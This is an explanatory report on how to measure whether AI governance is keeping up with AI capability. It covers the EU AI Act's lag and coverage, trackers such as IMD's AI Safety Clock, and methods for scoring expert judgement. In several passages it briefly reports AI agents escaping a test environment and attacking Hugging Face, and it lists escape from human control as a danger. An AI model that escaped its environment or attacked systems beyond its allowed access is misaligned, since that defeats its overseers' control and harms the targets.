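The longest completed lag among the first three rows is more than twice the shortest, so someone can make the EU look quick by stopping at 17 months, or slow by choosing 41 months or counting only a fine as action.

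The 53-month figure applies to GPT-4 itself because it is an older model. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 before August 2027, these duties would never apply to it.

The Commission appears to have gone no further than requesting information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November three campaign and research groups had published an open letter urging EU leaders to follow these requests with model evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

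Regulators have sanctioned AI companies under other laws. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that Italy's data protection authority, in a decision of 3 July 2026, fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The same authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release. An analyst who counts any binding order against an AI company could therefore put the lag at half a month.

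That would be a poor measure of control over dangerous capabilities, because the order concerned personal data. The order does show that a regulator can act quickly with existing powers, but regulators don't always do so. Character.AI launched in Italian in April 2024, and the authority opened its investigation that November. It reached a decision in July 2026, about 27 months after the launch.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, offers a stricter rule for when a lag ends. A response ends the lag if it changes an enforceable obligation, begins a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded scheme to help people adjust, or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. Liu writes about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, but the rule could apply more widely.

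Liu's rule rightly excludes summit declarations, but it leaves room for dispute about the AI Act. One reader might stop counting when the duties began, at 29 months, and another when the Commission could enforce them, at 41. A third might keep counting, since Mondaq describes the August 2026 information requests as preliminary to formal compliance proceedings.

### Why GPT-4 is a contestable start

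GPT-4 is a convenient starting point because it was a prominent model with a clear release date. But it is a product, not a capability, and much of what it could do was already visible in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. Measuring from that date lengthens every lag by more than three months.

The Commission had also proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before GPT-4. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added one after ChatGPT became popular, when they were already negotiating the bill. The 17-month lag makes EU lawmaking look faster than it was, because the Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

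An analyst interested in autonomous AI cyberattacks might measure the lag from a much later event, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The Act's duties on new general-purpose models had begun about 11 months earlier, so by this measure the law came first and the lag is negative. The Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks after the attack. This starting point is also flawed, because models could probably do much of what the attack required before anyone outside the companies noticed.

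Liu measures institutional delay from the moment someone verifies a signal, and counts the time before that as a separate observational lag. The same distinction would be useful for AI models. If a regulator acts within a month of learning about a capability that a developer had kept to itself for a year, the remedy is better disclosure, and faster lawmaking wouldn't help much.

A single lag also can't show whether the gap is widening, because it grows by one month every month until the law catches up and then stays fixed. An analyst has to compare lags for different capabilities, and one broad law can distort that comparison. The Commission's enforcement powers arrived about 41 months after GPT-4 and 12 months after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The lag appears to have fallen by more than two years, but only because GPT-5 was released closer to the same event.

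Leaving out unfinished cases can make the law look faster too. Suppose three dangerous capabilities appeared two years ago, and lawmakers responded to one after six months. Averaging only the completed lags gives six months, although the other two have already lasted 24. A fair summary would report all three and mark the unfinished ones as "more than 24 months".

Finally, the same lag can contain very different amounts of progress. If time horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, 41 months hold about six doublings. If they double every four months, the same period holds about ten. The lag in months could shrink steadily while the law still faced a larger jump in capability each time it caught up. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly compare the time between important changes to AI systems with the time an adequate response takes. They add that a slow response need not leave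 a system uncontrolled, because existing restrictions may cover the change or the developer may postpone deployment.

### Counting the capabilities that the law can reach

To measure coverage, an analyst lists specific dangers and checks whether a usable legal power exists for each one, instead of comparing how fast AI capabilities and governance are moving. A power can reasonably be called usable if a public body could exercise it today and it doesn't depend on an unresolved dispute about what the law means.

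The table applies this test to four capabilities under one law, the EU's AI Act, in early December 2026.

| Capability | Legal power | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by a released model | The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, restrict it and fine the provider | Yes |
| Help with biological weapons from a released model | The same powers, through the duty to reduce large-scale risks | Yes |
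| Escape from human control during internal testing | The same powers, if the Act applies before release | Contested |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent | A ban since 2 December 2026, enforced by national authorities and the AI Office | Yes |

Three of the four cases are covered, or 75%. The fourth is contested. Lawyers say the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond its reach (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026), but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). If a court agreed with her, coverage would rise to 100% without any new law.

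Constantin reports, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent its requests. If the Act doesn't apply to testing, the companies could argue that any further cooperation is voluntary too.

The law can also cover a danger before it becomes serious. In an interview reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that current risks lie mainly in cybersecurity and described AI-assisted biological weapons as a possible future threat. Coverage gives both rows the same weight, although a working power may be needed more urgently in one than the other.

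A capability can be "covered" even if the regulator can't forbid the capability itself. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a system's ability to produce sexual images doesn't by itself breach the ban on them. A provider breaches the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulator therefore has to judge the safeguards, which takes evidence and technical skill.

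Changing the test of "usable" changes the result more than most new laws would:

- If the law must name the capability in an outright ban, only sexual images count, and coverage is 25%.
- If the power must already have led to a fine under the Act, coverage appears to be zero.
- If the regulator must be able to check a developer's claims independently, coverage is hard to determine. The open letter that Uuk describes complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

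The coverage percentage also depends on how the analyst lists capabilities. If the analyst split cyberattacks into finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them and carrying out attacks, the Act would cover five capabilities out of six, or 83%. Adding a new danger that no law covers to the original four would cut coverage from 75% to 60%, even though no government had given up a power. That fall might be useful to readers, since new capabilities are one way law falls behind, but the publisher should report it separately from a fall caused by a repeal.

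The table includes only one law, which makes it easy to check but leaves out criminal law, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. Hung and colleagues use "coverage" to mean how much attention documents give a topic, which is a different measure, but their warning about general laws also applies here. A low figure is a reason to look for other powers before concluding that none exist.

A coverage table is useful mainly because it shows readers the individual rows. A reader who sees only "75%" wouldn't know that the doubtful case is escape from human control. For the same reason, Sienicki and Sienicki prefer separate requirements for different kinds of failure.

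Coverage and lag can also correct each other. As Liu notes, institutions may respond quickly to the deployments they can see while most go unreported. Their average lag would look short, but a low coverage figure would show that they were missing most deployments.

### What each meaning assumes

| Meaning | What the analyst can do without | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | True zeros, if only the direction matters | One unit for capability and authority, with equal steps |
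| Ratio | A shared unit | Equal steps and a true zero on both scales |
| Legal lag | Scores for capability and authority | Agreed start and end events, and a rule for lags that haven't ended |
| Coverage | A score for general capability | A fixed list of dangers, a test of "usable" and a choice of weights |

The difference and the ratio are the hardest to calculate, because both need a measure of binding authority with equal steps, and no existing measure has them. Lag and coverage rely on judgements that outsiders can inspect. A critic can dispute the choice of GPT-4 or the word "contested" in a table, and recalculate the result within minutes.

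Between August and December 2026, the gap narrowed in one sense and widened in another. On 1 August, the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the ban on sexual images had not begun, so none of the four capabilities in the coverage table was covered by a usable power under the Act. By 2 December, three were, so the gap in coverage had clearly narrowed. Over the same months, the lag between GPT-4's release and a first fine grew from about 41 months to more than 44. New models also came out, so capability and authority both rose, but no available scale can show whether the difference or the ratio between them widened.

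## How existing directional trackers work

Several organisations report which way AI risk or AI governance is moving, although there is no agreed scale for measuring either. To interpret these reports, readers need to know what the publisher claims to track, what evidence it collects, who makes the judgement and how that judgement becomes a number. Most of the publishers discussed here explain their purpose and evidence in detail but say little about how they turn that evidence into a number.

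### The AI Safety Clock

The business school IMD, in Lausanne, Switzerland, launched its clock in September 2024. In IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, midnight stands for the point at which significant harm could come from "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", IMD's term for AI systems that act on their own, outside human control. The minutes are symbolic and don't correspond to calendar time.

IMD assesses AI on three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it can work without people, and execution is how much it can do in the outside world, for example through robots, infrastructure or weapons. IMD argues that each dimension makes the others more dangerous. An AI that finds weaknesses in financial markets could cause widespread disruption if it can also trade on them without anyone knowing, but could cause much less if a person has to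 approve every trade.

If the dimensions reinforce each other, averaging them would be misleading. Suppose IMD scored AI at 0.9 for sophistication, 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for execution. The average would be a fairly high 0.63. Multiplying the scores would give only 0.08, which fits better with IMD's view that even a very capable system poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. IMD's public explanation doesn't give a formula or show whether IMD scores the dimensions separately.

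Michael Wade, the IMD professor who speaks for the project, says that effective regulation could slow the clock or even reverse it. But IMD's idea of regulation is much broader than binding authority, and includes international guidelines and AI companies' own safety policies as well as national laws. IMD says it assesses non-binding guidelines differently from formal regulation because they may lead to law, but it doesn't explain how much less they count. In principle, the clock could move back because companies had adopted better safety policies, even if no regulator had gained any power.

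The evidence comes from a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. IMD's researchers add desk research and the views of independent experts. The volume of news, like incident counts, depends on how closely journalists follow AI, so somebody has to decide what the stories mean. In its explanation, IMD doesn't name the experts, describe how it combines their views, or say who makes the final decision.

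### From 29 minutes to 18

IMD first set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight. It cited rapid technical progress and regulators' difficulty keeping up, but it judged AI agents to be at an early stage and saw little advanced AI in critical infrastructure. It then seems to have moved the hand to 26 minutes in December 2024, 24 in February 2025 and 20 in September 2025, for broadly similar reasons: more capable models, more independent agents and more military use.

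On 16 March 2026, IMD (2026) announced a further move, from 20 minutes to 18. The table lists some of the developments IMD cited from the previous six months.

| Area | Examples that IMD cited |
|---|---|
| Sophistication | Four companies released leading models within 25 days |
| Autonomy | Microsoft, Google and GitHub launched tools for building or running AI agents |
| Execution | Companies put humanoid robots to work, and AI navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80% |
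| Regulation | The EU began enforcing its bans on some uses of AI, while the US government moved to challenge state AI laws in court and pressed Anthropic to drop safeguards for military use |

Finland had become the first EU country with full powers to enforce the AI Act, while the American moves went in the opposite direction. IMD reports both but gives only a net change of two minutes, so readers can't tell how it weighed them. European enforcement might have reduced the advance from three minutes to two, or it might have made no difference.

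It is also unclear which developments counted towards the move. The announcement covers job cuts at the payments company Block and at Amazon, for instance, though these cuts have little to do with AI escaping human control. If they influenced the setting, the clock measures something broader than its definition suggests.

IMD expected the clock's next move to depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds. It named agents that operate continuously across organisations with minimal oversight, and models that plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which looks close to what IMD described. But the clock was still at 18 minutes on 5 September. IMD may have judged that the attack didn't cross a threshold, or it may not have reviewed the setting yet. It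 moved the clock in September 2025, so anyone citing 18 minutes in December 2026 should check for a later reading.

The hand of IMD's AI Safety Clock has moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in 18 months. IMD has never shown that each minute represents the same increase in risk, and it says that it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AI. The clock's rate therefore can't be used to forecast when AI will become uncontrolled, even though extending it would put the hand at midnight in about August 2028.

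Parts of IMD's explanation also date from the launch. In its answers to common questions, IMD still gives the reading as 29 minutes and praises California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. At launch, IMD wrote that it expected to update its methodology regularly. If it has, some of the movement since then could come from the new methods, and an outsider could not separate that from a change in risk.

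### How the Doomsday Clock moves back

IMD's clock uses the format of the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. That clock represents how close humanity is to destroying itself, originally through nuclear war and now also through climate change, biological threats and technologies such as AI. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board usually reviews it once a year and consults a board of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates. The Doomsday Clock also relies on expert judgement, without a published formula.

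The Bulletin has moved the clock's hand in both directions. It started at seven minutes to midnight and reached two in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs. In 1963, the year of the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Bulletin moved it to 12 minutes. It reached 17, its furthest from midnight, in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and the two countries signed a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals. In January 2026 it stood at 85 seconds, its closest ever.

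The Bulletin has moved its clock back eight times. Several of those moves followed binding agreements between states, so there is a record of what its experts accept as an improvement. IMD has no such record yet. It has named laws it considers promising, but it hasn't shown how strong a law would have to be to move its own clock back by even a minute.

Four forward moves don't show that IMD's clock can only go forward. AI did advance quickly in those 18 months, and the Bulletin hasn't moved its own clock back since 2010 either.

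### The AI Governance Monitor's health score

The AI Governance Monitor focuses much more on law. Peter Howitt edits it from Gibraltar as part of a network of monitors on subjects such as armed conflict and financial crime. According to the June 2026 version of its *Methodology*, its purpose is to track the mismatch between AI's abilities and the rules that apply to them.

Each weekly issue has 16 sections on topics from new models and lawsuits to military AI and staff moves between companies and regulators. A development qualifies if it is new that week, would matter to a senior professional, has a traceable source and doesn't repeat another item. The preferred sources include official legal texts, court filings, preprints and AI companies' research blogs, followed by specialist media and then the general technology press.

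AI Governance Monitor also gives the state of AI governance a single score, from 0 to 1, and a direction. On 13 June 2026, its front page showed 0.58 and "stable". The page described the score as a weighted combination of five components but didn't show the components or their weights, and the methodology page mentions the score without giving a formula.

Without the weights, even complete data on the components wouldn't be enough to reproduce the score. In this invented example, the five components stand at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3:

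| Weights | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% for each component | 0.58 |
| 40% for the strongest, 15% for each of the others | 0.66 |
| 40% for the weakest, 15% for each of the others | 0.51 |

The direction is just as hard to check. "Stable" could mean that nothing changed, that the score moved by less than some minimum, or that one component fell while another rose. For example, the overall score could stay the same if legal powers weakened in the same week that companies published better safety policies. The history of past scores promised in the methodology would help, but the June front page showed only the current score.

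The June front page rates five risks, including compute concentration and unclear liability. Howitt's published methodology lists a different five, including export controls and disinformation, and rates them on a different scale. Because the two don't fully match, a reader can't safely assume that the five components are the five risks on the front page, or use either source to fill in what is missing from the other.

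### Confidence labels and legal categories

AI Governance Monitor's confidence labels also don't match its methodology, which defines four: confirmed, probable, uncertain and speculative. The June front page used "confirmed", "high" and "assessed", but the methodology doesn't define the last two.

"Confirmed" is also weaker than it sounds. It requires support from at least one source in the top tier, which includes AI companies' own research blogs, so a company could confirm a claim about itself. Howitt seems more careful than the rule requires. He labelled a reported advance in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only "assessed" because nobody outside the company had reproduced the test results.

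AI Governance Monitor's tables are more useful than its score for measuring binding authority, because they show details that a single score would hide. One table tracks seven layers of the EU's AI Act separately, including the text of the law, technical standards, national enforcement and decisions by the AI Office. In June, it correctly listed the AI Office's decisions as "not yet active", because the office's enforcement powers only began in August.

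Some of the entries are unreliable, though. One still described a 28 April negotiating meeting as taking place "today" more than six weeks later. Other cells were blank, and a section on staff moves contained placeholder text. In a table comparing countries, the column for binding instruments included India's advisory framework, which the same cell called non-binding. For the United States, the column listed five state laws and a June 2026 executive order on reviewing models before release, although the Monitor explains elsewhere that companies can decline the review without penalty.

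The ratings of AI companies are also open to dispute. In June, the Monitor rated Anthropic's safety posture as "maintaining". Four months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, a change that IMD called striking in its March announcement. The Monitor's rating may describe only recent weeks, which would make it accurate, but it would still mislead a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic's commitments are weaker than a year ago.

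### Testing for missing standards

AI Governance Monitor's "Standards Vacuum" test compares the dates when legal duties under the EU's AI Act take effect with the publication of the technical standard that companies would use to comply, both of which are observable. The test is active when a duty applies, or is about to, before the EU has published the standard. In the first quarter of 2026, it was active because no such standard had appeared in the EU's Official Journal and the first major deadline was in August.

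Anyone can repeat this test because laws and standards have publication dates. It also identifies a specific problem and the bodies that could solve it, which a numerical score such as 0.58 cannot do.

The rule for ending the alert is less convincing. Howitt downgrades the alert once the EU publishes at least one harmonised standard, but companies need many, on matters from data quality to human oversight. One publication could therefore end the alert while most of the standards were still missing.

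The rule also does not account for postponed duties. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay meant that those systems were no longer subject to a duty without a standard, at least for the moment, although nobody had written the standard. Under the published rule, the alert would stay active. If Howitt ended it anyway, the delay would make the law seem to be working better. Recording the two dates separately would avoid both results.

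The Monitor's register of gaps sounds even more useful for tracking binding authority. The methodology describes it as a standing list of areas where no binding framework applies and only voluntary commitments restrain developers. If the list is kept up to date, it would be close to the coverage measure, which records the dangers that a usable legal power covers.

The register on the June front page instead listed five gaps in AI Governance Monitor's own evidence, under the heading of what the editors "don't yet know". For example, they lacked independent replication of benchmark results and did not know how the EU's Scientific Panel would assess models. Publishing these uncertainties is good practice, and few trackers do it. Still, a shorter list would mean that the editors had learned more, and would not show that regulators had gained any power.

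### Frontier Watch and people with a stake

*Frontier Watch* tracks how close AI is to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its "Singularity Index", introduced in July 2026, estimates how much of the distance AI has already covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the superintelligence threshold (Caruso, 2026).

Caruso justifies the index by arguing that the best-known forecasts come from people who profit when others believe them. His examples include Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, who said in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away and by mid-2026 said it was about two years away. SoftBank was meanwhile circulating a pitch deck that based its valuation on superintelligence. Caruso also notes that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a definition of artificial general intelligence tied to profit, which the companies narrowed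 in late 2025 and deleted in April 2026.

These examples show that forecasters had a financial interest, but not that it caused the changes. AI also improved quickly in those years, and many people with no investment in it shortened their forecasts too.

Frontier Watch asks that panel members not work for any company it assesses, according to *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability*, by its publisher, Q16 PBC. The rule reduces bias from employment but also excludes a source of information. Employees may have used models that the public hasn't seen, and unreleased models have sometimes been well ahead of released ones. The rule may also leave other conflicts of interest, because a person can own shares in an AI company without working there.

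Each panel member scores the most advanced AI separately, using the same set of questions. This reduces the risk that members follow a confident colleague, as they might in a meeting. The headline number covers five areas:

- Reasoning, which has the greatest weight
- The pace of capability gains
- Autonomy
- AI's ability to improve itself
- Computing power and infrastructure

The index also uses measurements of AI capability, but Caruso doesn't give the weights or explain how the measurements combine with the panel's scores. Frontier Watch publishes the median and the spread of opinion, never individual scores, and updates them only when a round of questions is complete, so a dramatic product launch can't change the index between rounds.

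The biggest difficulty is that the index estimates how much of the way to superintelligence AI has covered. Nobody can measure that share without knowing where the endpoint is, and Caruso acknowledges that it has no crisp definition. If the panel came to believe that superintelligence was harder to reach than they had thought, the index could fall in a quarter when AI had clearly improved. The median can also change because different people answer. Caruso considers the choice of experts the weakest part of the method and asks readers to criticise it.

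In July, Frontier Watch had a preliminary figure on its dashboard while it was assembling the first full panel. Caruso had promised not to publish any reading until at least ten qualified people had responded, but it is unclear from his description how many responses the preliminary figure was based on. Q16 PBC scheduled its first full quarterly round for 1 to 31 October 2026, after a practice round in September. The index can't show a direction of change until there are results from at least two comparable rounds.

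Caruso discloses a financial interest. Q16 PBC has no AI model to promote, but it sells a version of Frontier Watch with more analysis. He argues that this gives him a reason to be accurate, not to favour any particular date. That may be true in the long run, but subscriptions could rise when the index does.

The Singularity Index doesn't measure law. Frontier Watch considers "governance and containment" only as context and never includes it in the score. Caruso gives no scale or rule for turning that context into a separate reading. Leaving it out of the score is sensible, because a new law doesn't bring superintelligence closer or push it further away. But it means a rising index can't show whether the gap between AI and the law is widening, since the law may have moved further in the same quarter.

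### An observatory without a single verdict

Globaïa's *Faster Than Oversight* presents many charts on AI without combining them into one score. Its five chapters and eight headline numbers draw on sources including Epoch AI, METR, company accounts and public incident databases. Each chart has its own source and date, and the publisher last updated the data on 1 December 2026.

This format lets readers see how strong each piece of evidence is. Globaïa labels ways in which AI could fail as "demonstrated", "observed" or "projected", which separates failures that have occurred in working systems from those that exist only in theory. It also explains that expert estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend on the question asked. One survey gives 10% for human extinction or permanent loss of power, while another gives 5% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

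Some of the charts can't show a trend. Globaïa's sample includes one incident per type of failure per year, while the OECD's full record has more than 14,000 entries. The sample is good for illustrating what can go wrong, but its yearly count depends on how many types of failure are on the list, so it can't show whether incidents are becoming more common.

Globaïa puts the ratio of AI capability spending to safety spending at about 700 to 1 if it counts only private investment in AI, and about 1,400 to 1 if it adds the capital spending of large technology companies. The safety figure is Globaïa's own estimate, and if the true amount were twice as high, both ratios would halve.

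Only the chart of overall capability and METR's time horizons update automatically each month. Globaïa gives the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 174 in November 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The index had put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. The seven-point difference is about half a normal year's progress, but it may not mean that AI improved that much in two months.

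That subtraction is unreliable because Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an earlier edition, almost four points higher than in Globaïa's chart. If GPT-6 Astra's score had dropped by the same amount, the two-month gain would be closer to 11 points. A tracker should calculate changes within one edition of the index and save each edition so readers can see which scores later changed. Globaïa also asks whether the November jump was a one-off.

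Until November 2026, the chart used an index from the research company Artificial Analysis. Globaïa's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* explained that the company added harder tests to the index in September, which lowered almost every score by about six points. Comparing a model's August score with a September one would have suggested that AI had got worse. The next version re-scored only the newest models, so new scores could no longer be compared with those from 2023, and Globaïa switched to Epoch's index.

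Globaïa kept the same conclusion under the chart when it switched indices, telling readers that capability was accelerating faster than any earlier general-purpose technology on record. A chart of AI scores alone can't establish that, because the comparison requires data on earlier technologies, such as electricity and computers, measured on a common scale.

The title *Faster Than Oversight* also compares the pace of AI development with that of oversight, but the observatory's listed sources barely support the comparison because they document AI development much better than oversight. Globaïa groups the sources under capability, risks and incidents, economic forces, and forecasts and opinion. None of these groups covers legal powers or enforcement, although one source, Stanford's *AI Index*, counts laws.

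### Which trackers compare AI with the law

A few smaller projects compare AI with governance. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, which contains the matrix of 21 governance texts and 29 risks, argues that governance follows what institutions are able to do, not how large the risks are. But it seems to be a one-off exercise, so it shows the gap at one point in time and not whether it is growing or shrinking.

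A hobby project that its creator describes in *Case Study* opens with a number between 0 and 1. The number combines model capability, a "regulatory gap", the frequency of incidents, the intensity of competition between companies, and public awareness. Visitors can change each factor with a slider, which shows them how much the result depends on judgement. The regulatory gap presumably already compares AI with the rules, so adding capability as a separate factor would count AI progress twice, and the number could rise even if the law had kept up exactly.

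Of the established instruments, the AI Safety Clock comes closest to a direct comparison, because IMD considers technical progress and regulation together each time it sets the clock. But that setting is a single private judgement that also covers voluntary policies. The AI Governance Monitor is meant to make the right comparison and collects more of the legal evidence, but some components of its score are undisclosed. None of the instruments described here has a published method for comparing AI capability with binding authority alone and reporting whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

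| Instrument | Does it measure binding authority? | Does it measure risk or capability? | Does it compare the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Clock | Partly, mixed with voluntary policies | Risk, judged from three dimensions of AI | Yes, in one undisclosed judgement |
| Doomsday Clock | No, though treaties have influenced it | Risk of global catastrophe | No |
| AI Governance Monitor | In its legal tables; unclear in its score | In weekly reports and risk ratings | It aims to, but the score's formula is undisclosed |
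| Frontier Watch | No; governance is only context | Capability, as a share of the way to superintelligence | No |
| Globaïa observatory | Barely | Both, in separate charts | In its title, but not in a score |
| Project in *Case Study* | Only through a "regulatory gap" that users can adjust | Both, as factors in one number | It adds them together |

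## Where human judgement enters, and how it can be checked

IMD's clock and the AI Governance Monitor's score both depend on judgements that readers can't inspect. Even a better formula would need somebody to decide what to count, but publishers can write those decisions down, have several people make them separately and show how far those people disagree. Political scientists who rate democracy have done this for years, and they still argue about whether their ratings can show a trend.

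### Five decisions behind a reading

| Decision | Example | How a publisher can let others check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing indicators | Whether to count the model evaluators a regulator hires | List what it left out, and why |
| Setting weights | Whether a fine counts for more than a new statute | Recalculate with other weights |
| Coding an event | Whether a court ruling added to a regulator's power | Have two people code it separately |
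| Calling the direction | Whether three gains and two losses amount to "narrowing" | Fix the rule before seeing the data |
| Overriding the formula | Rejecting a score that one faulty test has distorted | Publish both results and the reason |

The third decision shows why judgement can't be removed. To code whether the European Commission has a usable power over unreleased models, for example, somebody has to predict how a court would read the AI Act. Good lawyers may disagree, and more data won't settle the question until a court rules. Leaving out all contested powers is also a judgement, because it treats them as absent.

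If a publisher counted only the powers that a regulator has already used, coders would still have to decide what counts as use, as the European Commission's "simple" requests for information showed. The count would also miss unused powers that work because developers fear them.

The choice of weights can matter as much as coding. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (Wei Meng, 2026) ranked ten requirements in UNICEF's guidance on AI and children by the size of their governance gaps. Each score was an equally weighted average of four components. When 5,000 random sets of weights replaced the equal weights, the resulting rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.56 with the original. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, so 0.56 means that roughly 10 of the 45 pairs of requirements swapped order on average.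 A directional tracker could run a similar test by applying each random set of weights to both months and reporting how often the result was "widening".

Overrides are sometimes justified. METR effectively made one when it declined to treat any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, and it published all three. But a publisher might override only the results it dislikes. Readers could detect this from a public log if, for example, nine out of ten overrides made the gap look wider.

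### Written rules and double coding

A codebook defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. For a tracker of binding authority, one entry might read: "Code a gain if a public body can compel something today that it could not compel last month. Code bills and announcements as no change." Coders practise on old events, then code new ones without seeing each other's answers. The publisher calculates their agreement before they discuss their answers. A third person then settles the disputed cases, records the reasons and clarifies the codebook where it was vague.

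The AI Pluralism Index, which rates how far people affected by AI can influence its developers, has unusually detailed scoring rules. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* credits only practices that leave public, dated evidence. A press release that doesn't describe a process or its outcome earns nothing. When public claims conflict, coders choose the more cautious interpretation and log the discrepancy. Two people separately code a sample of the evidence for each release of the index.

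Mushkani's index also handles missing evidence by calculating three scores, one that counts every unknown as zero, one that ignores unknowns, and one that gives them full marks. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 when unknowns were ignored, but coders had evidence for only about 40% of the indicators. If that share was the same in all four parts of the index, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73. A tracker of AI law could use the same method for powers whose status is unknown.

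### What a kappa of 0.52 means

Two coders will sometimes agree by chance, especially if they both use one category often. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. In the invented example below, two coders judge whether each of 40 events gave public bodies more authority over AI developers, less authority, or neither.

| | Coder B: gain | Coder B: no change | Coder B: loss | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
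| Coder A: gain | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Coder A: no change | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Coder A: loss | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total for B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |

They agree on 15 + 8 + 5 = 28 events, or 0.70 of the total. Each coder uses "gain" for half the events, "no change" for 30% and "loss" for 20%. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 of the events. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

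κ = (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52

The coders therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is "moderate" agreement by a common rule of thumb, though the rule's boundaries are arbitrary. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 40 events, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.75.

Moderate agreement can still support a monthly reading if the balance of events is clear. Suppose the tracker subtracts losses from gains and a third person settles all 12 disputes. The 40 events would give a net gain of 4 under the least favourable decisions and 20 under the most favourable. Authority rose in both cases, but the size of the rise is very uncertain.

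Most months will have fewer events. In a month with ten, the coders might agree on three gains, two losses and two events that changed nothing, but disagree on the other three, with one coder seeing a gain and the other a loss each time. Agreement is again 70%, but the net result could be anywhere from −2 to +4. The publisher should report "undetermined" until someone resolves the disputes, and should explain how they were resolved if the direction depends on them.

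Kappa can also be low even when coders rarely disagree. If each coder marks 36 of 40 events "no change" and the other four "gain", and they agree on 34 events, raw agreement is 85%. But chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only 0.17. In months with few changes, a publisher should show the full table as well as kappa, because all the disagreements are over which events are gains.

### Delphi rounds

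Double coding suits events that leave a record, while the Delphi method is for questions with no record to check, such as how much weight to give a power to recall a model relative to a power to demand documents.

Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone the median, the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the publisher takes the median and reports how much disagreement remains.

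Suppose nine experts first give a recall power between 1 and 10 times the weight of the power to demand documents. One explains anonymously that a regulator could rarely justify a recall without first obtaining documents. After reading this, the others revise their answers, and the range narrows to between 2 and 5. Anonymity helps because experts can change their minds without embarrassment and are less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

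Agreement reached this way isn't proof of accuracy. Some experts may move towards the median to finish the exercise, and the facilitator can influence the result by choosing which reasons to circulate. Publishing the first-round answers lets readers see how much the answers changed during the process. A Delphi panel is too slow for most monthly decisions, so a tracker's maintainers might run one each year to set weights and then recalculate past readings with them.

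### How V-Dem adjusts for strict and lenient raters

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to rate countries on questions such as how free citizens are from political killings. About five experts rate each country for each year, usually on a scale from 0 to 4 with a written definition for each number. Even with these definitions, one expert may choose "somewhat" where another would choose "mostly" for the same conditions.

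Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe the statistical model that adjusts for this. It assumes that every rating comes about in three steps:

1. The country has a true level, z, which nobody can observe directly.
2. The rater perceives z with some error. The typical size of that rater's errors is σ.
3. The rater compares this perception with personal thresholds, τ, and chooses the matching category.

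The chance that a rater chooses category k is then:

P(k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

F gives the probability that a random error, measured in units of σ, falls below a given value. For example, two raters might answer a yes-or-no question about whether a legal power is usable, with z = 0.5, σ = 1 and normally distributed errors for both. The strict rater says yes only when the perceived level is above 1, and the lenient one when it is above 0. The strict rater will say yes about 31% of the time and the lenient one about 69%, although they judge the same power equally accurately.

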